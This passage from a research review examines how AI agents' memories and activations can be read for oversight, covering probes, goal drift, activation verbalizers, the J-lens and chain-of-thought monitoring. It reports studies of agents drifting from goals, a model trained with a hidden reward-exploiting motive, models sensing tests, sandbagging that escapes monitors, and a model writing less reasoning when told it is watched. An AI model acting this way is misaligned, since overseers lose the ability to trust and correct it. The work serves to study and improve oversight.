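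Length barely predicts recall, so the gap is much larger. However, in one comparison, a probe on a hidden state computed from only the system prompt and task description scored 0.717, while one using the full context scored 0.780. That text presumably stays the same throughout a task, so most of the score must come from recognising tasks that often require recall, rather than moments when the agent needs it. The same text gave only 0.604 for compression. Scoring the probes only on pairs of steps from the same run would remove this advantage.

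Probes on the last token did better than probes on the average over all tokens, by 0.119 for compression and 0.069 for recall. This would be expected if the model gathers relevant content at the point of action. The compression signal was stronger in layers closer to the output. The recall signal peaked at 0.780 about halfway through the network, but the lead over the final layer was smaller than the variation between splits.

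It is less clear whether the probes detect a need that the agent itself represents or only an observer's judgement of what the agent needs. Each label is one language model's judgement of a situation, and the probes predict it from another model's activations as that model reads the same text. In the system built on these probes, Qwen3.5-9B only monitors the task, while a separate model such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash or GPT-5.6-Luna performs it. The observer could detect that the agent has lost a piece of evidence even if the agent's own activations don't register the loss.

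Wang and colleagues call their claims predictive rather than causal, and they did not edit any hidden states. They also used the compression probe in a system that summarises older history and moves it to an external store when at least three of five trained versions of the probe agree. With this system, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 73% fewer tokens on 260 tasks and scored 69.4, compared with 69.9 without it.

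This is a useful saving, but it doesn't show that the probe picks good moments to compress. Testing that would require comparing the system with one that compresses at random moments or at a fixed length. In the 40-task comparison, summarising at regular intervals scored as high as 70.2, against 68.0 for the probe-based system, though it used 2.6 times as many tokens.

In another of their tests, losing old text lowered the agent's score. The agent scored 70.0 with both compression and retrieval from the store, but 63.7 when the researchers switched off retrieval, so that compressed history never came back. The recall probe did not contribute to this difference, because the system retrieves summaries whenever its store has any.

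### When an agent drifts from its goal

An agent can also depart from its goal while the instruction is still in its context. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, studied this in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt tells the agent to maximise profit, and messages from stakeholders press it to cut emissions instead. At each step, the drift score is

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that oppose it) / total budget

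If the agent puts 70% of its budget into profitable stocks and 30% into the others, the score is 0.3. Complete drift scores 1.

Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted from its original goal, while the newer models, all from 2025, showed almost no drift. The researchers then gave the newer models the history of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash picked up the drift and generally increased it. Models that reason before acting resisted it better, but only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal.

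In a harder version, the agent had to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then pursue profit instead. GPT-4o-mini handled the first phase and ten steps of the second before another model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others recognised the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the stocks they already held.

The effect depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to rank patients by insurance status while under pressure to rank them by medical need. Only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably in this setting after taking over from a drifting agent. A model's tendency to obey the system prompt over a contradictory user message poorly predicted whether it would drift.

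The original goal never left the context in the first test, so the cache still held it. There are at least two explanations for the drift. The model may fail to bring the goal forward when it chooses a trade, or it may bring the goal forward and then give more weight to the pattern of earlier trades. Behaviour alone can't distinguish them, but a probe might, if the experiment met several conditions:

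1. The researcher places the same drifting history after two system prompts, one asking for profit and the other for low emissions. The trades are then identical, so a probe can't infer the goal from them.
2. The probe reads the activations just before the model chooses a trade. At the system prompt's own tokens it would find the goal every time.
3. The probe's score is compared between runs that recover and runs that continue to drift. A lower score in the drifting runs would suggest that the goal does not reach the decision. Equal scores would suggest that something later outweighs it.
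4. The researcher copies the goal's representation from a recovering run into a drifting one. If the trades change back, and an equally large random edit has no such effect, then its absence was at least part of the cause.

We found no study that has tried this on a drifting agent. Menon and colleagues came close to the first condition in a purely behavioural test, rewriting the system prompt after 15 steps and leaving the rest of the history unchanged. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, while the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the GPT and Gemini models usually switched to the new one. Probing the two versions of Claude, or a similar pair of open models, just after the rewrite would be informative.

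Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, tried to separate drift into two failures: abandoning a plan and confusing the objects it refers to. The agent played simple games while ordinary program code stored its plan and showed it to the agent at each step. When Arjmandi removed this store, the share of steps that abandoned the plan rose from 0 to 100%, but the agent did not confuse objects. In those runs, however, the code computed the reference plan without showing it to the agent, so the agent could hardly have abandoned it. The figure also comes from two usable runs, and no agent completed a level in any of the 52 runs.

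A probe would also have to compete with methods that only read text. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, define drift more broadly, as a temporary subgoal crowding out the overall task. In one example, an agent finds the actress it needs in its first search and then searches for the same film three more times. They trained a second agent, a monitor, to read the goal and the record of the run and step in when needed. The trained monitor raised scores on seven question-answering benchmarks by 6.66 points on average, with fewer than one intervention per task. Without that training, the same monitor raised them by only 1.84 points.

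### Answers that are encoded but not given

Probes can find correct information in a model that gives a wrong answer. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) named this pattern "know but don't tell" after probing models as they read long contexts. The models' activations often revealed where the crucial passage was, even when the models failed to use it in their responses.

The name overstates the finding. A model can encode where a passage is without encoding what it says. A probe also has an advantage over the model because it is trained to find a specific fact. The finding is consistent with the distinction between decodable and used information, but it doesn't show that the model had worked out the answer and failed to express it.

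Later work is mostly about facts that models learned in training and hold in their weights. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reviews several studies in which probes read the right answer while the model's output was wrong. In one 2025 study, models ranked the correct answer above the incorrect ones but failed to produce it even after extensive sampling. *Structured but Silent* (2026) extends the comparison to more abstract properties, such as which capabilities a request calls for. It compares a probe's prediction just before the model answers with the same model's classification in words.

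*On the Tip of the Tongue* also tests for hidden knowledge without a trained probe, by giving the model the first token of the correct answer and checking whether it can complete the rest. As a control, it gives the model the first tokens of wrong answers that are of the same type and equally likely beforehand. A researcher could adapt this to agents by, for example, giving the agent the first token of a password it read 300 steps earlier. If the agent then completes the password, which nobody could guess from one token, the information was in the cache and the agent could reach it with a better cue.

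Written reasoning often helps a model, but it may make this problem worse. *RecaLLM* (2026) describes a failure it calls "lost in thought", in which a long chain of thought makes it harder for the model to retrieve information from its context. The fall in map accuracy after GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning does not necessarily show the same effect, because the grid was still in the cache and the model could consult it again when needed.

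### Memories stored as vectors

Some agents store their experience in learned memory vectors instead of text. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, calls this latent memory and describes three ways to make it. A separate model can generate the vectors, the agent can reuse states it has already computed, or it can compress existing states such as the KV cache. *FlashMem*, for example, reuses the language model's own states, so it doesn't have to encode the history a second time.

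The vectors usually enter the model alongside ordinary text. A language model first turns each token x into a vector E(x), and *ElasticMem* (2026) describes how memory vectors z take their place in the same sequence:

E(x₁), …, E(x_T), z₁, …, z_B

The model processes these B extra vectors as if they were tokens, though they need not correspond to any word.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveMem*, store the vectors in a tree, with broad parts of a task near the root and details further out. A small network, the controller, manages the tree while the language model stays frozen. At each step, the system does the following:

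1. It takes the language model's last hidden state as a description of the current situation.
2. Starting at the root, it moves repeatedly to the most similar branch, and stops when no branch is similar enough.
3. It averages the vectors along that path, and the controller combines the average with the current hidden state.
4. The controller turns the result into two, four or eight vectors and places them in front of the current observation.
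5. It can also add a new vector to the tree or update the one at the end of the path.

At the end of an episode, ActiveMem removes vectors associated with low rewards and merges similar ones. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the language model Qwen3-8B scored 58.9% alone and 95.6% with ActiveMem.

When Wu and colleagues stopped inserting the vectors, the score fell only 6.6 points, to 89.0%. In the design they describe, the memory can reach the frozen model only through these vectors, so the score should have fallen close to 58.9%. The paper's main text doesn't explain what the model received instead, so the drop is a poor measure of how much the agent relies on the vectors.

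Stored vectors can be more useful to an agent than the full text of its history. *Memorilla* (2026) tested an agent on text adventures that required it to explore rooms and reach a goal within 50 turns. With latent memory, the agent finished 37.5% of new games in at least one of three attempts, compared with 25.0% with its full history in context. The latent memory helped the agent escape from loops, which suggests that the vectors carried information about past failures that the agent overlooked in the text.

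Very little work has tried to find out what such vectors contain. The main text of *ActiveMem* does not try to decode them. *NextMem* (2026) uses "decoding" to mean feeding the stored vectors back to the language model so that it can answer. The closest work to a readout that we found is *One Token per Multimodal Evidence* (2026), which compresses each piece of evidence into a single vector, discards the original, and can reconstruct an image from its vector. As with the passages reconstructed from Mamba's state, the decoder may add plausible details that the vector does not contain.

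The vectors in the store are a better target for a probe than the vectors these systems insert. ActiveMem computes its inserted vectors partly from the current hidden state, so a probe could find the agent's present situation in them even if the tree were empty. *Memorilla* computes its inserted vectors afresh for each query, so they reflect what the memory returned for that query rather than everything it holds. Transplanting one run's store into another would test whether the agent uses the stored vectors.

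## Can a memory be read without knowing what to look for?

A probe can only detect what a researcher has thought to label. A researcher would have had to suspect the useless-key habit of Arghal and colleagues' agent before finding it with a probe. Nobody can list in advance everything an agent's memory might hold after hours on an open-ended task.

Sparse autoencoders don't need labels. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions d_i from many activations, and approximates each activation h as a weighted sum of a few of them:

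h ≈ Σ a_i d_i, with most of the weights a_i equal to zero

Someone then has to work out what each direction means, usually from the texts in which its weight is highest. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) shortens this step by training a language model to write an explanation from the direction alone. Other recent methods turn the activation directly into words, without using a dictionary.

### From numbers to sentences and back

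Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that they developed at Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, and works as follows:

1. The researchers take an activation h from one layer of the model under study, at one token.
2. A copy of that model, the verbalizer, receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
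3. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only z and produces a vector ĥ. It has no layers beyond the one that h came from.
4. Training reduces the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to small errors.

The score is the reconstruction's R²:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

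Here h̄ is the mean activation, so always guessing the mean scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Fresh copies of the model write nonsense when given an activation as if it were a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Training both copies on these descriptions gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

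To check whether the descriptions also became more informative, the researchers used five tests in which they knew what an activation should contain. Results improved during training for three Claude models, but sometimes only a little, as when the Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder's score on a classification test rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests are better for comparing autoencoders with each other than for showing that the method beats simpler ones.

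The method was most useful for suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language well before the model began writing in it. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found English translations of foreign prompts paired with answers in the original language.

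In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later looked back at that result. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributes to an output, supported this explanation.

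The researchers also edited descriptions to change what the model did. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. When they scaled the difference up enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" or "house" became the most common endings, though this worked only about half the time. Replacing the model's activation with the rebuilt one did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6.

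### Unspoken beliefs about being tested

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to look for signs that Opus 4.6 believed, without saying so, that it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as positive if a grading model found such a belief in any of the 50 descriptions. The grading model agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

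By this measure, 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding sessions were positive. More than 5% of transcripts were positive in 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never voiced suspicion. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the work, gives a rate of 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% for ordinary chats.

These percentages are hard to interpret because a transcript counts as positive if the description of any one of 50 tokens mentions a test. If each description had an independent 0.6% chance of mentioning one, 26% of transcripts would be positive (1 − 0.994⁵⁰). The figure could therefore reflect a belief that appears rarely and briefly. Some positive descriptions are also ambiguous, such as "Consistent with swebench task format", since a model can recognise a familiar format without expecting to be graded.

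Comparisons between conditions are more convincing. In all 11 evaluations where researchers made the prompts more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same. Adding a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations raised the rate in six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered the rate. But in a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions revealed less suspicion than the model's own words, partly because the relevant passage often fell outside the 50 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the measure as relative and warn that it is not calibrated.

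### Finding a hidden motive

The researchers ran the auditing benchmark on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to have a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share, such as liking chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and conceal why. An AI agent then investigated the model and succeeded if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting these preferences.

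Agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded more often than those without one, both when they had no training data to search and when they could search all of it. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in either case. When agents could search only the part of the data that contained the fictional study, they did well with search alone, and the natural language autoencoder did not improve their results. The output also depended on the layer, as an autoencoder for a later layer produced text about specific preferences but not about the idea of exploiting a reward model.

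This result is better evidence for auditing than for reading memory. The verbalizer began as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so its weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford study. It might have mentioned the study even if the activation represented only chocolate. An auditor wants to learn what the model knows, whether the verbalizer gets it from the activation or from its own weights, but someone reading a memory needs to know that the content was in the activation.

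### Why a false description can rebuild the activation

Training does not check whether a description is true. If the verbalizer mentions King Jungjong whenever the text concerns Korean history, the reconstructor can learn to treat the name as a code for Korean history. It will then rebuild the activation well even if the text never mentions the king.

Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found evidence of this gap. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev's descriptions were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Picking one item out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, which a description can supply without being accurate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same objection in its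 title.

A high reconstruction score is almost no evidence that an autoencoder's descriptions are true. The strongest support for this comes from an experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, which started the training of an autoencoder for the model Qwen2.5-7B with entirely implausible statements instead of Claude's sensible guesses. The finished autoencoder rebuilt activations nearly as well as one with a normal start, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Much of the plausibility of a normal autoencoder's descriptions therefore comes from the sensible guesses used to start its training.

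Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that their descriptions often contain false claims about the text, and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme were true more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average. The researchers could check all these claims against the text, but nobody can look up whether a claim about the model's beliefs is true.

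This distinction is helpful for an agent's memory because a researcher can check a claim about what happened at step 40 against the record of the run, but has no such record for a claim about a plan.

Others have tried to make the descriptions more truthful. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* adds a reward for names that occur in the text. In one Qwen model, this made names more accurate without losing the information needed for reconstruction, though the paper checked only exact matches. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trains on preferences between descriptions and reports that a 4-billion-parameter reader outperformed verbalizers matched to the larger models whose activations it read. A reader that isn't a copy of the model has less of the model's private knowledge to draw on, so using one may ease the problem with the Oxford study.

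### Words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a different Anthropic method, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later, and produces a ranked list of them. It doesn't need a second language model.

At each token, a transformer keeps a running vector that every layer reads and adds to. Let h_ℓ,t be this vector at layer ℓ and token t. A tiny change to it alters the final layer's vector at that token and at every later one. The researchers calculated these effects on 1,000 texts and averaged them:

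J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over texts and over all t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's usual last step, in which the matrix W_U turns a vector into a score for every word or word piece:

word scores = softmax( W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ) )

The averaging removes most of what is specific to one text and keeps the model's general tendency to put a concept into words. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and so assumes that middle layers represent information the same way the last layer does.

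The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" doesn't contain the word "spider", but the lens shows it in the middle layers. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers swapped the activation's components along the lens directions for "spider" and "ant". For example, if the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, an activation with components of 5 along "spider" and 1 along "ant" would have 1 and 5 after the swap, and the rest of the activation would be unchanged. In the experiment, the swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

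On 50 prompts of this kind, swapping the hidden concept produced the answer that fitted the new concept 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This swap took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the effect wasn't simply due to the direction for "ant" containing some of the direction for "6".

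The researchers also found directions for the hidden concepts without using the lens, and split each into two parts. One part was a sum of at most 25 lens directions and held about 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping that part changed the answer in 61% of cases, while swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28%. When they prevented the remainder from affecting the lens directions further on, swapping it changed the answer in 6% of cases. The part made of lens directions seems to matter much more for this reasoning than its share of the variance would suggest.

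A description could also, in principle, get its usual reconstruction score while omitting every concept the model is reasoning with, because lens directions account for at most 10% of the variance in whole activations and natural language autoencoders leave 20% to 40% unexplained.

Gurnee and colleagues list several things that the lens can miss:

- It names only concepts that fit in one token. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and other concepts may not appear at all. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends such readings to phrases.
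- It doesn't show how concepts are related. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" leaves out which belongs to which.
- It can miss well-practised processing. Sonnet 4.5 broke lines at the right width without any sign of a character count in the lens, though the count appeared when the researchers asked for it.
- Its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and sometimes make no sense in later ones.

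The third point applies directly to plans. If an agent has practised a behaviour until it is automatic, the lens may show nothing.

### Outside tests of the lens

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the lens paper. Dehaene and Naccache note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026) that the paper was still changing during their exchanges with one of its authors, partly in response to their questions. The published paper therefore includes much of its authors' reply to early criticism.

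In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda accepts that models store intermediate results in a form the lens can partly read. He and two colleagues reproduced several findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, some of them weakly, but the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed. On questions with a hidden intermediate fact, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate fact. Nanda suspects that their questions were too easy, and that pairs such as France and Paris are too closely related to separate. He considers the lens good for suggesting explanations but less good for confirming them, and expects many false alarms.

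*J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2* reports that the older logit lens ranked the correct word higher than the J lens did in all 11 layers tested on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Its author built the J lens from 30 texts and then from 150. A shortage of texts probably doesn't explain the result, since Nanda used 25 and the original paper found that 10 worked nearly as well as 1,000. The model's size or an error in the code seems more likely. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large models and leave open whether small ones have the same structure.

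### Asking an activation questions

Researchers can also train a model to answer questions about activations. Pan and colleagues introduced this approach as LatentQA, and Karvonen and colleagues call such models activation oracles. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes a typical oracle as a fine-tuned copy of the studied model that receives a question and one activation for each token of a text. According to the paper, an oracle can fail to report a concept even when the activations contain it.

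The question can also mislead the oracle. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rewording the question changed scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a refusal to help bypass electronic locks, invented a story about memorable brand names. An oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" can guess from the question, whereas a verbalizer that mentions Russian unprompted had no such hint.

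| Method | What it produces | Does someone have to choose the question? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A value for one fact | Yes | Misses everything else |
| Sparse autoencoder | Weights on learned directions | No | Directions need interpreting, and rare concepts may have none |
| J-lens | A ranked list of words | No | Misses relations and many longer concepts |
| Activation oracle | An answer in text | Yes | Can guess from the question |
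| Natural language autoencoder | A few short paragraphs | No | Invents details and is expensive |

An auditing agent was tested with these tools. Nanda interprets the results as showing that the J-lens did moderately better than sparse autoencoders and, in some settings, as well as natural language autoencoders. The J-lens did much worse on the language-switching and reward-hacking cases. The comparison favours natural language autoencoders because it partly uses their earlier findings as the correct answers.

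### From one activation to a whole memory

A natural language autoencoder reads one activation from one layer and one token, but an agent's memory may be a cache with 100,000 entries per layer or a large matrix in each of many layers. We found no natural language autoencoder, J-lens or activation oracle that takes a recurrent state, a KV cache or a set of compressed memory vectors as input.

For a transformer, a researcher can run the existing tools on the activations from which the model computed its cache. The lens takes little enough compute to make this practical. The autoencoder writes about 500 tokens per activation, so describing 100,000 tokens of history at a single layer would take 50 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduces sparse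 autoencoders that average over a whole turn of a conversation. Averaging reduces the work, but it shrinks anything present at only one token in a 1,000-token turn to a thousandth of its size.

Reading only the latest activation takes less compute but can miss most of the memory. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a transformer doesn't have to keep information active, because attention can retrieve it from earlier tokens when needed. In the corridor example from the start of this report, "red" might appear in the lens at step 1, vanish, and return only at the doors. A reading at step 250 would not show it, although the cache still held the colour.

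Compressed memories have been studied less. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026), a survey, concludes that it is hard to tell which facts they preserve or where a fact was lost. *SD-Cache* (2026) gives a partial view of one such memory by asking the model the same question after every update and tracking how the answer changes. It also traces which words of the text contributed to the memory and which the model drew on when answering. Someone still has to choose the question, and the tracing shows where the memory's content came from but not what the memory now contains.

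The closest work on recurrent states is *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026), which builds a sparse autoencoder for models that add the product of a key vector and a value vector to a matrix at each token. Each entry in the autoencoder's dictionary is also a product of two vectors, so it can replace one of the model's own additions. In a small Qwen3.5 model, replacing a single addition with a dictionary entry changed the model's predictions less than deleting the addition did in 92.4% of 4,851 cases.

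Deletion is a fairly easy baseline to beat. The typical disturbance fell by 63% in one layer, from 1.09 to 0.40, but by only 27% and 29% in two others. The test worked about as often on a small Mamba-2 model (88.1%) but did no better than chance on a larger Qwen model. Fewer than 1% of the dictionary entries reappeared when Young repeated the training from a different random start, so they can't be assumed to be the state's natural units. The entries Young describes respond to list punctuation, new names and factual phrases. The method shows what the model writes to its state at a given token, but not yet what an old state still contains.

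Reading a whole state would require changing the natural language autoencoder's input, objective and description length. In Young's Qwen model, one layer's state consists of 16 grids of 128 by 128 numbers. The verbalizer could receive these as 2,048 separate vectors, much as an activation oracle receives one vector per token.

The objective should reflect what the model can retrieve, since a state may contain numbers that no query ever reads. If S is the true state, Ŝ the rebuilt one and q a query, training could minimise

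average of ‖Sᵀq − Ŝᵀq‖²

If every query were (1, 0), only errors in the first row of the state would count, so the choice of queries would matter a great deal. Queries from ordinary text would rarely retrieve a password, so the description could omit the password with almost no increase in measured error.

A 500-token description is also too short to capture a full state. With a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, it can hold at most 8,500 bits, while the best single layer that Lindqvist and Orvieto trained recalled 3,442 pairs, or up to about 83,000 bits. Describing what changed between two saved states would be more realistic.

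If the lens were adapted to read stored values, averaging over texts would give an effect close to zero, because a stored value affects the output only when a later query matches its key, which rarely happens in a random text. A researcher could instead assume that the model has retrieved the value, pass it through the layer's output weights, and apply the ordinary lens to the result. This would list the words that each cache entry could contribute. This method may not work for learned memory vectors, which need not resemble words. Nanda raises a similar concern about models that reason in vectors instead of text.

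Any such reader would need a stricter test than reconstruction, because a language model can generate a plausible past from the recent text. A researcher could take two corridor episodes that differ only in whether the light at step 1 is red or blue, and give the reader the saved state from step 250 of each. If the reader mentions red for one and blue for the other, the difference must come from the memory. The researcher would also have to count how often the reader describes events that appear in neither record.

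## What can memory reading add to the oversight of agents?

Companies that run AI agents mostly oversee them by watching their actions and, when the model reasons in text before acting, reading that text. Reading an agent's memory takes extra compute and access to the model's weights, so it is worth doing only if it can reveal something the actions and text don't.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations argue for monitoring the text a model writes as it reasons. An automated monitor reads this chain of thought and flags suspicious passages, so that the developer can block or review the action. They expect this to work because models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks and often do so on easier ones.

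The claim about hard tasks follows from the design of a transformer. An attention layer can read what the same layer stored for earlier tokens, but not what a higher layer stored. Information therefore only moves up through the layers until the model writes a token and reads it back at the first layer. A model with 100 layers can do at most 100 layers of work in a row before some of the result has to pass through the text.

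This limits how much a model can work out without writing, but not how much it can remember. At step 500 in the corridor, a transformer could look up the light's colour from step 1 in its cache and choose the left door in one pass through its layers. Its chain of thought would not need to mention the light. An unstated goal could persist in the same way. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a chain of thought can look harmless while the model does harmful reasoning in its activations, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

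### How much the text reveals

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two easily computed measures: legibility, which is how easily a reader can follow the text, and coverage, which is how much of the necessary reasoning the text contains. Low coverage suggests that some of this reasoning is missing but doesn't show which part.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes more direct tests on Astra, a model released in September 2026. A second model, the monitor, answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. The monitor saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything. At most lengths, Astra's chain of thought revealed less than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because it was shorter and more often empty. Astra's actions revealed more than Sol's, but a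 monitor that saw everything still generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Success at following instructions about the form of its chain of thought (chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Deliberate errors that a monitor caught from the chain of thought, when the model had instructions to avoid detection | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

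The UK AI Security Institute made the first of these measurements and warns that the figure for Astra may be too high if the model saw some of the problems in training.

In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target. When the prompt also mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote much less of it, and in some successful attacks it wrote none. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack.

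Monitoring an agent's actions helps less when the agent does badly on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, the first stage of OpenAI's production monitor caught almost none of the deliberate errors, even with the full record. A deliberate error looks the same as an honest one, so activations may add the most here. A probe might find the right answer in the activations of a model that gives a wrong one, although that alone would not prove intent. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating.

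### The dispute over Astra's design

On September 1, 2026, two days before the release, The Information reported that part of Astra uses recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer. This design sends each token through the same block of layers several times before the model writes the next one, so the model can do more computation without writing text. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the reaction. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that, if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, responded with expletives.

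Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours. He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, but said the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4, released in 2023, could do little in a single step, so a model at most twice as deep should still have to write down much of its reasoning.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …* that several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI could later increase the number of loops with little or no retraining. Raschka, who writes about language-model design, is more sceptical of the alarm. Reusing layers does not in itself suppress written reasoning, and making a model larger can also reduce how much it needs to write.

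The factor of two is still some cause for concern. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an analysis posted the day after the report, cites a rough estimate that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can solve problems twice as long without writing out its reasoning. By that estimate, doubling the layers, which equals about 2.6 such increases, would let a model solve problems about six times as long. Looping the same layers probably adds less. The analysis also cites an estimate that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors in one test, which makes Astra's depth look less worrying. Its guess is that Astra uses three or four loops.

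It is still unclear how much the design contributed to Astra's lower monitorability. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. That statement doesn't cover the rise in what Astra can do without writing, which OpenAI found to be correlated with the rise in control. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, calls the cause unclear and considers greater depth a possible contributor. When CNN later asked why Astra is less monitorable, OpenAI pointed to the system card and a September post by Pachocki, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?*

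### Looping within a step and remembering across steps

A model that runs a 60-layer block twice does 120 layers of sequential computation, as an ordinary 120-layer model does. When it starts the next token, its only internal record of the past is its KV cache, as in any transformer. Looping therefore adds sequential computation within a step but no new memory between steps. In a classic recurrent network such as an LSTM, each step applies another nonlinear update to the hidden state, so after 500 steps the state can hold the result of 500 sequential updates with no text in between.

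Looping can still change what the memory holds, because a model that does more computation per token can store more complete results in its cache. For example, it could store a whole plan where a shallower model might store only the first moves.

The difference is larger if the loops share cache entries to save space. Suppose a model loops four times per token and keeps only the entries from the last loop. The first loop at the next token then reads what the fourth loop stored at the previous one, so information can travel from late processing back to early processing without passing through text. The longest chain of processing that isn't written out grows by about three loops per token, so it could reach about 3,000 loops after 1,000 tokens. A limit on depth per token would not prevent this. It is unclear from Pachocki's statement whether the figure applies to one token or to a whole passage.

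Redwood Research proposes a measure that would cover both cases: the longest path through the computation that doesn't pass through ordinary text. For a standard transformer, this depth is roughly

layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ context length + 17)

where the width is the number of values in each token's vector, and both logarithms are rounded up. With 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 131,072 tokens, the result is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 4,920. Running all the layers twice doubles it to 9,840. If the model instead fed its own activations back in for 1,000 steps without writing, the depth would be about 4.9 million. According to Redwood Research, no open chain-of-thought model exceeds 17,000.

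Notes and summaries in text add nothing to the measured depth, but a chain of memories stored as vectors increases it. Mamba passes a hidden state from token to token, yet its depth is only moderately higher than a transformer's. This is because its update is linear in the old state, so many updates can be combined in a few parallel operations.

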